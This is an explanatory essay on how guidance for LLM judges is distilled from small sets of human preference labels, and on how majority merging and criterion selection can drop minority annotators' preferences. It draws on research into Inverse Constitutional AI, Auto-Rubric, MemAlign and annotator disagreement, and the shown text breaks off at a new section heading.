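# Whose preferences survive when guidance for AI judges is distilled from a few labels

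## How a few preference labels become instructions for an AI judge

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that developers prompt to grade or compare AI models' responses. Developers use these judges to rank models on benchmarks, filter data and provide feedback for training new models. They rely on judges most for advice, conversation and writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. A judge's judgments depend heavily on the criteria in its prompt, which are written rules such as "prefer the more concise response".

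At first, researchers wrote these criteria by hand. Newer methods extract them automatically from examples of human choices, sometimes fewer than a hundred, and produce a short list that a judge can apply to later cases. Papers call such a list a rubric, a constitution or a set of guidelines; "distilled guidance" covers all three. The people who made the choices rarely agree on everything, and a list of ten or twenty rules can't include all that they wanted, so only some of their preferences end up guiding the judge.

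### Labels, scores and written rules

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label from a person, called an annotator, marking the better response. Annotators often do more than pick the better of two responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT model, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Other projects ask for ratings from 1 to 5. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually keep only which response won and discard the margin, meaning how much better it was. Meta used the margin in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

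The standard use of these pairs is to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score so that another model can learn to produce responses that score highly. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

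$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) gives 80%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,\text{chosen})-r(x,\text{rejected}))$ over all the pairs. The formula has one score per response and no term for the reader, so it gives the same 80% whether four people in five always prefer A or everybody prefers A four times in five.

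No one can tell what annotators wanted by inspecting a model's weights, and the labels are hardly easier to interpret. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) argued in *Constitutional AI* that no one can feasibly summarise what tens of thousands of labels mean collectively. They therefore wrote the aims down as 16 principles about harmlessness, which they admitted choosing in a fairly ad hoc way. They then had a language model choose the better response in each of 182,831 pairs, using a principle drawn at random each time.

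An LLM judge works in much the same way, but without training for the task. The developer gives a language model instructions, a prompt and two responses, and asks for a verdict. One set of instructions that Lambert reprints, from the 2023 chat benchmark MT-Bench, asks the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" and to ignore length. Even this short list contains a preference, since it includes level of detail but not brevity. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Rubric System* that reward models reduce many-sided preferences to one opaque number. Their judge compares two responses on each criterion, using a scale from −2 to 2. The result is a weighted average of these scores, computed outside the judge so that anyone can inspect the parts.

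Some written criteria apply to a single prompt. Lambert gives the example of a ten-item rubric for a request about museum artifacts, whose first item checks that the response names exactly five. Distilled guidance has to work across prompts, so its gaps matter. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) warn in *PReMISE* that a flaw in a reusable rubric can spread through a benchmark, a data filter or a training run. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, each principle guided about 11,400 comparisons on average. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted criteria from 70 preference pairs, then trained another model on data labeled by the resulting judge.

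### From five people to a verdict

Suppose a developer wants a judge for health questions. One prompt in the collection is "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together?" The short answer is a single sentence: most adults can, if they keep to the dose on each packet. The detailed answer begins with a paragraph on how the two drugs differ before giving the same advice. It then explains how to space the doses, who should avoid ibuprofen (people with stomach ulcers, for example) and when to see a doctor.

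The developer chooses the annotators and prompts before labeling begins, and those choices limit everything that follows. Five different annotators might have voted unanimously. If every prompt in the collection called for a long explanation, the labels could not show who wanted a short one.

In the ibuprofen pair, four annotators pick the detailed answer and the fifth picks the short one. The fifth annotator reasons that a person with a headache wants to know quickly whether the tablets are safe, and chooses the same way on every question of this kind. This is a minority view, meaning a preference that a smaller part of the annotators, or of the affected population, holds consistently. It makes the pair a contested pair, one on which annotators split for reasons other than error. However, an accidental click would have produced the same label. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out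 in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a preference label records a choice and not the rationale behind it.

Methods for extracting criteria generally take one label per pair, so the developer now merges the votes into the majority label, "detailed". The file is then the same as it would be after a vote of 5 to 0. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) merged four annotators' votes this way in one experiment and broke ties at random. The developer could instead have stored a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each option, which here is 0.8 for the detailed answer and 0.2 for the short one. Fitting a reward model to that soft label would push the detailed answer's lead on this pair toward 1.39, whereas fitting it to the majority label alone would push the lead up without limit.

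Clifford and colleagues divide the rest of the work among three roles:

- The discoverer proposes criteria.
- The annotator model applies each criterion to each pair.
- The executor combines the results into one verdict.

Language models serve as the discoverer and the annotator model, and one model can do both jobs under different instructions. (The original term is "annotator"; the longer name distinguishes the model from human annotators.) The executor may also be a language model, or a fixed rule such as a majority vote over the criteria.

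The discoverer receives the ibuprofen pair with its label and writes down rules that might explain the label. The rules it proposes depend heavily on the wording of the request. If the developer asks for principles that explain why the detailed answer won, as Findeis and colleagues do, the discoverer is unlikely to propose brevity. Roy and colleagues instead ask for 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses differ, with a score for each response on every criterion. Brevity can then be a candidate even though the brief answer lost.

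The pool fills up fast, mostly with near-duplicates. In one run by Roy and colleagues, on a public preference dataset called UltraFeedback, repeated merging shrank 3,151 candidate criteria to 711, of which 20 made the final rubric. To choose among candidates, a developer can test them against the labels. The annotator model takes a criterion to a pair and records a vote for one response or the other, or "not applicable". Coverage is the share of pairs to which the criterion applies (some papers say relevance), and accuracy is how often its vote matches the label on those pairs. With 60 labelled health questions, the invented results might look like this:

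| Criterion: prefer the response that... | Applies to | Coverage | Matches the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names who should avoid a treatment | 9 pairs | 15% | 8 | 89% |
| answers likely follow-up questions | 42 pairs | 70% | 30 | 71% |
| opens with a direct answer | 20 pairs | 33% | 15 | 75% |
| is shorter | 50 pairs | 83% | 24 | 48% |

The developer drops the rule that favours shorter responses, because it predicts the labels no better than chance, and keeps the rest. Roy and colleagues use length and brevity as their example of this pattern, in which a criterion distinguishes the responses in many pairs but matches the preferred one only about half the time, so their selection step removes it as a weak signal. A figure near 50% can mean that nobody cares about length, or that some people always want short answers and others never do, and the developer can't tell which from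 the merged labels. Criteria can also be lost because they are rare. Findeis and colleagues by default discard any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, which would have removed the rule about who should avoid a treatment if it had applied to five pairs instead of nine.

Three criteria remain. On the ibuprofen pair, the annotator model picks the detailed answer on warnings and follow-up questions, and the short answer on directness, because the detailed one starts with pharmacology. The majority vote is "detailed", which matches the original label. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the original label, and it is most informative on pairs not shown to the discoverer.

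Then a new question comes in about whether coffee counts towards the water a person should drink each day. Again there is a short, direct reply and a long one that opens with background. The criterion about warnings does not apply. The criterion about follow-up questions favours the long reply and the one about directness favours the short reply, so a majority vote ends in a tie. A priority vote, which follows the most accurate criterion that applies, picks the short reply because the directness criterion is 75% accurate and the follow-up criterion is 71% accurate. A language model acting as executor could pick either reply, because the three criteria don't specify how to resolve the conflict. This illustrates Clifford and colleagues' argument that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule.

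### Three senses of "survive"

Whether the fifth annotator's preference survived depends on what "survived" means. If it means being represented in the labels, the preference survived as one vote in five until the merge removed it. If it means being stated in the guidance, the preference survived only in part, because the rule about shorter responses is gone but the rule about directness covers part of what the annotator wanted. If it means affecting verdicts, the answer varies by case. The short reply on coffee wins under a priority vote, but the short answer on ibuprofen loses under both voting rules.

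A preference can survive in the guidance without affecting the verdicts, because its criterion may be outvoted every time the executor counts the votes. Verdicts can also reflect a preference that is missing from the guidance if the language model acting as executor already favors it.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is a problem and what to do about it. Xie and colleagues argue that preferences compress well, so a short list of criteria captures most of what people want and further labels mainly repeat it. Others argue that disagreement carries information about the question or the people answering, and that merging the votes destroys it. Some would keep the whole distribution of labels and train models to learn an 80 to 20 split, whereas most training now aims at the majority choice. Others think that groups who consistently want different things need separate guidance because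 no single list can serve them all. Still others draw on voting theory to argue that no rule for combining judgments is neutral, so developers should choose theirs openly and defend it.

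## The case that a short list of criteria captures most of what people prefer

People who compare chatbot answers tend to prefer factual, logical and well-organised ones, whatever the question. Xie and colleagues, who first published their method as *Auto-Rubric* (2025), build on that assumption. They describe human preference criteria as having "low intrinsic dimensionality", meaning that preferences vary in only a few independent ways.

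Written lists also have practical advantages. A developer can fix a list that favours padded answers by deleting a line, whereas a reward model with the same fault has to be retrained on new data. Developers can also easily reuse a list with another judge. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged using criteria written by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, its average score rose from 75.3% to 79.3% across the four benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used.

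Supporters accept that a list loses some information. Findeis and colleagues call theirs a "lossy" compression and concede that an unreadable reward model may be the better choice where accuracy matters most. They also extract separate lists for groups and individual users, so the view allows different lists for different people.

### Working backwards from labels

The approach goes back to Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025. It turns Constitutional AI around, starting from the labels and looking for the principles that would best reproduce them:

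$$\arg\max_{c}\ \big\{\, \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n \,\big\}$$

Here $c$ is the list of principles, $p_o$ stands for the original labels, $p_M(c)$ for the labels that a language model $M$ gives when it judges by the list, and $n$ is the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the reconstruction accuracy. Nobody can search through every possible list of English sentences, so the algorithm approximates the best one in five steps:

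1. Generate. A language model sees one pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice. By default it does this under two differently worded requests.
2. Cluster. An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the program groups principles whose numbers are close.
3. Subsample. The program keeps one principle from each group, at random.
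4. Test. The language model casts each remaining principle's vote on each pair, as in the health example.
5. Filter. The program discards principles that hurt reconstruction or seldom apply, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top $n$.

The last step ranks criteria by correct votes minus incorrect votes, which favours criteria that apply often. Among the invented health criteria, "answers likely follow-up questions" would come first with a net score of 18, from 30 correct votes and 12 incorrect ones. The rule about who should avoid a treatment would come third with a net score of 7, although it was right 89% of the time.

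Findeis and colleagues first tried the algorithm on labels that followed rules they had written. Each set had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. In one set, the labels favored cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream, choices on which neither people nor models should lean either way. In the second, they favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third set reversed those labels. The researchers then extracted principles from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, and tested them on 65 others. They did this once with the majority labels and once with every label reversed.

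| Labels | Judge | Agreement without principles | Agreement with extracted principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, green, lemon | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |

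The first row is good evidence that a written list can convey a preference. The judge had no built-in preference for lemon ice cream, but a handful of sentences recovered from 30 labels brought its agreement to 87%. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing and filtering and picked principles at random, agreement fell to 52%, so the result depended on the labels. But they measured agreement on the same 30 pairs used to produce the principles, and those labels followed three rules. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find a compact structure that someone has built into the labels, but it can't show that human preferences have such a structure.

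AlpacaEval comes closer to that question, but its results are harder to interpret. On the original labels, GPT-4o did slightly worse with principles than without. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it focused on the short list and neglected finer distinctions it would otherwise have drawn. On the reversed labels, its score rose from 27% to 66%, but a complete reversal is easy to describe. The researchers suspect that a few contrary principles can push a model into an "opposite persona", reversing its choices even on matters the list doesn't cover. If so, the list worked partly by triggering a general reversal. Inverting every verdict GPT-4o gave without principles would have scored 72%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores barely changed with the same lists.

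Findeis and colleagues also repeated the reversed test with 324 training pairs, five times as many, and found 61% agreement. More labels should add nothing if a short list of criteria captures most of what people prefer, but also if a few sentences can convey only a limited amount of information, however many labels they are based on.

### Seventy pairs and a stopping rule

Xie and colleagues test criteria on individual pairs of responses before selecting any. A model proposes criteria for a pair and then uses them to judge it. If its choice disagrees with the label, it tries again with the failed criteria as feedback, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, these rounds raised the share of pairs whose criteria reproduced the label from 86.1% to 95.8%. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores, the share reached 99.2%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference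 to GPT-4 scoring more uniformly than people do.

This produces a large pool of overlapping criteria, and the next job is to choose a varied subset. For that they use the coding rate, a measure of how much space a set of embeddings fills:

$$\mathcal{C}(E_R, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\, E_R^{\top} E_R\right)$$

$R$ is the set of criteria chosen so far, and $|R|$ is the number of criteria in it. $E_R$ is a matrix whose columns are the criteria's embeddings, and $E_R^{\top}$ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. The entries of the product $E_R^{\top} E_R$ give the similarity between each pair of criteria. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, $\det$, grows when the embeddings point in different directions. The tolerance $\varepsilon$, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5, determines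 how much detail the measure leaves out.

For example, with embeddings of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a second, unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10. Adding a copy of the first then lowers it to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria and the copy adds no new direction.

Finding the best subset outright would take too long, so the program is greedy. At each step it adds the criterion that raises the coding rate most:

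$$r_{k+1} = \arg\max_{r \,\in\, \mathcal{R}_{\text{pool}} \setminus R_k}\Big[\mathcal{C}\big(E_{R_k \cup \{r\}}, \varepsilon\big) - \mathcal{C}\big(E_{R_k}, \varepsilon\big)\Big]$$

$R_k$ is the set after $k$ choices and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pool}}$ is the whole pool. The process takes in new pairs ten at a time and stops after two consecutive batches with a gain below 0.002. On HelpSteer3, the gain turned negative at the sixth batch and the process stopped at the seventh, after 70 pairs (about 1.5% of the data). Xie and colleagues conclude that the list had saturated and that the remaining data "essentially repeats the same evaluation principles".

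A language model then sorts the surviving criteria into five dimensions, each with a few concrete checks:

- factual accuracy and consistency with the context
- strict compliance with the request
- clarity and structure
- comprehensive and coherent coverage
- fidelity to the tone, characters and setting of the conversation

Xie and colleagues fixed the number five in advance, so it's no evidence about how many dimensions human preferences have.

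Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, scored 74.37% on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and 80.91% with the list in its prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on the same Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.20%. The list-guided judge took a majority vote over ten runs, which helped it, but its list came from only 70 pairs. But another Skywork reward model, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 90.93% over the four benchmarks, higher than any judge that Xie and colleagues guided with criteria.

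### From ten examples to large collections

Developers can already use a version of this idea in MLflow, an open-source platform for building and monitoring AI applications. Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a method in which an expert reviews a judge's verdicts and explains what is wrong with them. In one example, the judge approves a reply to a customer who has been charged twice, while the expert finds the reply correct but too cold. A language model turns such comments into general guidelines, which are included in the judge's prompt every time. MemAlign also stores individual examples and retrieves the few most relevant ones for each new case.

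Databricks tested MemAlign, a method for adapting AI judges, and saw visible improvement after 2 to 10 examples. Adapting a judge to up to 50 examples cost about $0.03 and took 40 seconds, compared with $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes for the other methods it tested. MemAlign is now the default in MLflow's guide *Judge Alignment*, which recommends at least 10 labelled traces (records of single runs of an application). MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* still marks the method as experimental.

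The guide advises developers to include several experts to capture different perspectives. But its sample code for testing the finished judge compares the verdict on each trace with the first human label it finds, so a second expert's disagreement would not change the accuracy figure.

MemAlign also doesn't rely on a short list of guidelines alone. Databricks keeps stored examples because some situations "resist easy generalization", and performance dropped when its researchers removed either the guidelines or the examples.

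Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, use far more data. They gather pairs from many public preference datasets and have a language model contrast the chosen response with the rejected one. The model writes "hard rules", which restate explicit demands in the prompt, and "principles", which describe more general qualities. Liu and colleagues keep a set of criteria only if the model reproduces the original label when using it. They then train one model to write criteria for each new prompt and another to judge by them. With 8 billion parameters each, the pair averaged 68.5% across their benchmarks, against 58.9% for a single Qwen3-8B doing both jobs without this training. The result supports the use of written criteria more than it supports a short list, since each prompt gets its own list and both models need training. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) is closer to the short-list approach,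 and extends the sequence of generating, verifying and condensing criteria to multimodal generation.

### What the stopping rule measures

The gain ran out after 70 pairs, but this is weak evidence that human preferences are compact, because gains would also shrink if preferences were sprawling. If every embedding has length 1, the coding rate can never exceed $1/(2\varepsilon^2)$, which is 2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. (The logarithm of the determinant is at most the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix added to $I$. Each of the $|R|$ entries equals $1/(\varepsilon^2|R|)$, so they sum to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a list of any length.) If people had hundreds of criteria with nothing in common, the coding rate would still reach 1.68 after ten of them and 1.94 after sixty, and each new criterion from the 43rd onward would add less than 0.002.

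The fall below zero is better evidence, because entirely unrelated criteria would never cause one. By the sixth batch the new candidates were close to the old ones in wording, but Qwen3-32B had written all of them. A model that repeatedly has to explain why one answer is better may well cite clarity and accuracy even where the annotators had different reasons.

Each criterion also takes up one column of the matrix, whether one annotator held it or all of them did, so the measure doesn't show whether a minority's preferences have been dropped. The opposite preferences "prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the longer answer" share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding model could place them close together, and a rule that penalises similarity might then keep only one.

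The criteria can also conflict. The HelpSteer3 list includes concise wording under clarity and sufficient detail under coverage. All five annotators of the ibuprofen pair could endorse that list, but they disagree about which of the two matters more when an answer can't have both, and the list assigns no weights. People may well share a few criteria and still differ on many verdicts, so even conclusive proof that the criteria are few would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

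A more direct test is to see how well short lists predict human choices that weren't used to write them. Clifford and colleagues did this on three datasets with lists of 30 principles and six sets of models. A language model judging by the lists matched 64.5% of held-out labels on average, and 65.5% after they refined the principles, compared with 50% by chance. The highest achievable figure isn't known exactly, but it is certainly below 100%, because annotators disagree with one another, and probably somewhat above 65%, at least on some data. GPT-4o matched 73% of the AlpacaEval majority labels without a list, and in tests by Liu and colleagues a trained 14-billion-parameter judge matched about 75% on HelpSteer3. Given these results, it is generous to say that short lists capture most of what people prefer.

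### Shared criteria, or a judge that already knew

The high scores that Xie and colleagues report come from benchmarks with a correct answer for each item. RewardBench2 tests whether a judge can spot factual errors, follow precise instructions, check mathematics and recognise unsafe replies. Its Ties section has prompts with several acceptable answers, and the list helped most there, raising Qwen3-32B's score from 56.86% to 82.35%. But even in Ties the acceptable answers are fixed in advance, so an annotator who always prefers the shorter reply cannot affect the score.

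Liu and colleagues compared a commercial model judging directly with the same model judging by criteria that another model had written for each prompt. The criteria raised accuracy from 13.2% to 42.5% on the precise-instruction part of RewardBench2, and from 70.3% to 71.4% on HelpSteer3, where the right answer is whichever response human annotators preferred.

Xie and colleagues also tested lists from different sources. The table gives average accuracy over their four benchmarks.

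| Judge | No criteria | Hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | Inverse Constitutional AI | Criteria from human labels | Criteria from AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.84 | 82.25 | 84.45 | 84.60 | 84.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.47 | 82.92 | 83.54 | 86.26 | 85.09 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.33 | 87.77 | 87.75 | 88.85 | 88.04 |

For Qwen3-8B, the three extracted lists score within 0.2 points of one another, although they came from two different algorithms and one drew on GPT-4's scores while another drew on human choices. Xie and colleagues interpret this as robustness, reasoning that the criteria must be widely shared if such different methods and data give similar results. They also ran the whole procedure five times on different samples of human labels. Each run produced a different list, but the scores on RewardBench2 varied by only about 0.4 points.

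The same figures could also mean that the judge can already recognise a good answer and that almost any sensible list prompts it to check. Qwen3-8B scored 81.84% with no criteria, so the human labels account for less than three points of its 84.60%. When Xie and colleagues chose criteria at random from their pool, Qwen3-32B still rose from 75.55% to 79.11% on RewardBench2, more than half of the improvement from selecting them by coding rate. The list even improved judgments of mathematics, though it has no rules specific to the subject. In one case the judge penalised premature rounding under a general criterion about accuracy, using knowledge that came from the model.

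Neither explanation is sufficient alone. A judge learned to prefer lemon ice cream, which it would not have done if it only needed reminding, and the choice of list made a difference of almost three points for Qwen3-32B. Still, where people and the judge already agree, a high score doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the labels. Measuring that requires preferences that people hold and the judge does not, and these benchmarks contain few of them.

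### Correcting what is on the page

Supporters also argue that any method trained on human choices will pick up some preferences its developers don't want, and that written criteria at least let developers see them. Findeis and colleagues tested candidate principles on about 13,000 preferences from three datasets. A rule favouring "overly lengthy" responses matched 57% of the choices in Chatbot Arena, and a rule favouring numbered lists matched 73% in AlpacaEval where it applied. Both preferences would be hidden in a reward model's weights, but a developer can delete them from a written list before the judge labels anything.

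Xie and colleagues offer some evidence that explicit rules help with the first of these habits. They trained one chatbot on pairs labelled by their judge and compared it with another trained on a Skywork reward model's choices. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the Skywork version won slightly more often, 55.1% to 54.2%. After an adjustment for style, which includes length, its win rate fell to 50.3% while theirs rose to 57.0%. They attribute this result to criteria such as clarity and conciseness. *From Weights to Words* (2026) makes trained preference models editable in a similar way, by expressing what they have learned in natural language that people can revise. MemAlign lets users delete a piece of feedback together with the guidelines that came from it.

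Editing the criteria changes whose preferences survive. A developer who removes a rule favouring long answers puts their own judgment ahead of that of the annotators who chose those answers. That may be justified, particularly if the annotators mistook length for quality.

People also can't edit a criterion that is missing from the list. Findeis and colleagues warn users not to treat the absence of harmful biases from a list as a sign that the data has none, and the same caution applies to legitimate preferences. A developer reading the three surviving health criteria would see nothing wrong with them and no sign that a rule about length had been dropped.

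## The case that disagreement among annotators is information

In the health example, the developer dropped the rule favouring shorter answers without knowing whether any annotator had consistently wanted them. Each annotator's individual votes could have shown this. Researchers who treat disagreement as information would have kept those votes separate, at least long enough to ask whether annotators disagreed because of the question, the instructions or differences among themselves.

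### From noise to signal

Dataset builders traditionally assumed that each item had one correct label and that annotators who chose another were wrong. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that "disagreement is not noise but signal". They asked crowd workers to name the relation between two medical terms in a sentence. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence about how DDT helped control the insects that spread typhus during the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce. That sentence only loosely connects antibiotics to typhus, so the split was a fair measure of its vagueness. The pattern of answers stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence.

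Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines, the usual response to low agreement, removed disagreement but didn't improve the labels. One set of guidelines from 2002 told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital in a sentence about her going elsewhere to escape it. Agreement can also come from how annotators are paid. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because an honest one could cost them pay.

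According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement among annotators persists as more labels are collected, even on the seemingly objective question of whether one sentence follows from another. If the disagreement were only noise, more labels should make it fade.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, examined whose judgments are lost when labels are merged by majority vote. They compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels on eight tasks, using Cohen's kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the task of spotting disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 annotators who judged whether a text was positive also had very low scores. Among all 1,481, White annotators averaged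 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant difference by gender or political affiliation.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. Balancing the annotators by race would probably still leave many individuals poorly represented. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that some of the low scorers may simply have been careless.

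Most builders of hate speech datasets still settle on one label per item. The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) counted 48 datasets that use a simple majority, 27 that bring in additional annotators and nine that discard disputed items. For 78 datasets, more than half of the total, the builders report nothing about who the annotators were.

### Mistakes, unclear instructions and differing values

A developer who wants to act on a split vote needs to know what caused it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes and illustrates them with DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety.

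A majority vote treats three kinds of disagreement alike, though each calls for a different response. Some annotators mistakenly marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, when the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better training and quality control would help with that. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, because the instructions didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough. The remedy there is to clarify the instructions. Finally, people can understand a task and still disagree because their values differ, in which case developers have to work out how to accommodate more than one view.

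Ambiguity and differing values are hard to tell apart. Suppose annotators were told to pick the more helpful answer in the ibuprofen pair. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Perhaps four annotators wanted information and the fifth wanted something to act on at once. That looks like a badly worded instruction. The developer could fix it by adding that a helpful answer covers likely follow-up questions, and the next vote would be 5 to 0.

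But the fifth annotator would still want short answers to health questions and would only have stopped voting for them, while the developer would have decided whose idea of help counts. Oesterling and colleagues make the same point about the principle that AI systems should encourage freedom, equality and brotherhood. It is vague, but nobody can make it precise without taking sides. Researchers also disagree on how to classify such cases. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement from unclear guidelines as noise, whereas Aroyo and Welty would keep it.

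Random choices are easier to separate from settled ones, but not with the labels that developers normally collect. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes between two options can't reveal why people split, however many votes there are. Three quite different groups of people, for instance, would all produce an 80 to 20 vote for the detailed answer:

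| The group | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Four in five always want the detailed answer, one in five always the short one | 32% | 0% |
| Everyone picks the detailed answer four times in five | 32% | 32% |
| Three in five always want the detailed answer, the rest have no preference and guess | 32% | 20% |

The first column of figures never changes, and it is the only one that a developer with anonymous votes can estimate. Asking the same people again supplies the second. Saravanan and colleagues show that

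$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two different people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers. The quantity $\tau$ measures persistent disagreement. (Score each choice +1 or −1 and take every person's long-run average; $\tau$ is the variance of those averages.) It is 0.64 for the first group, 0 for the second and 0.24 for the third. To find out how many people are guessing, the developer also has to let annotators answer "no preference".

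A developer who asks annotators the same question twice still can't tell whether they disagree because they read it differently or because their values differ. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer each time. The developer would have to ask annotators how they understood the word, or compare their answers across several related questions.

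### What reward models do with a split vote

The best-known evidence on preference pairs comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had been published only with merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers also restored the high-disagreement pairs that HelpSteer2's builders had removed before publishing it. Leaving aside pairs where people had only slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

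They then read samples of the split pairs to find the causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, the two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting, taste and vague prompts also came up often. Factual errors and other defects in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. The fifth annotator's wish for a short answer is therefore an ordinary kind of disagreement, and most of the sampled pairs were contested rather than the result of slips.

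Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people are divided between them. For one model, trained on merged HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they split, and 1.34 when they split strongly. Even when most annotators called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86.

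Another test measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen, strongly split pair a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Reward models that give each response a single score were right between 40% and 49% of the time.

Training on every annotator's label instead of a merged one barely changed the result, so merging was not the whole problem. The result went from 46% to 44% on MultiPref and from 48% to 49% on HelpSteer2. Using all the labels did lower the MultiPref model's confidence. On pairs where annotators agreed, the probability it gave to its favoured response fell from 79% to 67%. But its confidence fell on all kinds of pairs, and it got no better at identifying the ones that called for caution. Models designed to predict a spread of reactions to each response did better, reaching 65% at best.

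On MultiPref, an LLM judge using a hand-written prompt named a winner about as often when annotators were split (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often for split pairs (57.3%) than for agreed ones (64.6%), but not for strongly split ones (65.0%). When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should have complied with a request or refused it, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Such a judge will give low scores to a chatbot that refuses whenever a substantial minority would want it to.

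The base models are old, but later tests with other measures support the same conclusion. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used four datasets, including both of these, and reports that a handful of simple reward models combined matched the annotators' vote shares more closely than any single reward model did. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between people's scores and those of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.431 on 500 items, but 0.250 on the most disputed 60% of them. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since an average score means less when people disagree widely.

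### Where offensive speech becomes hateful

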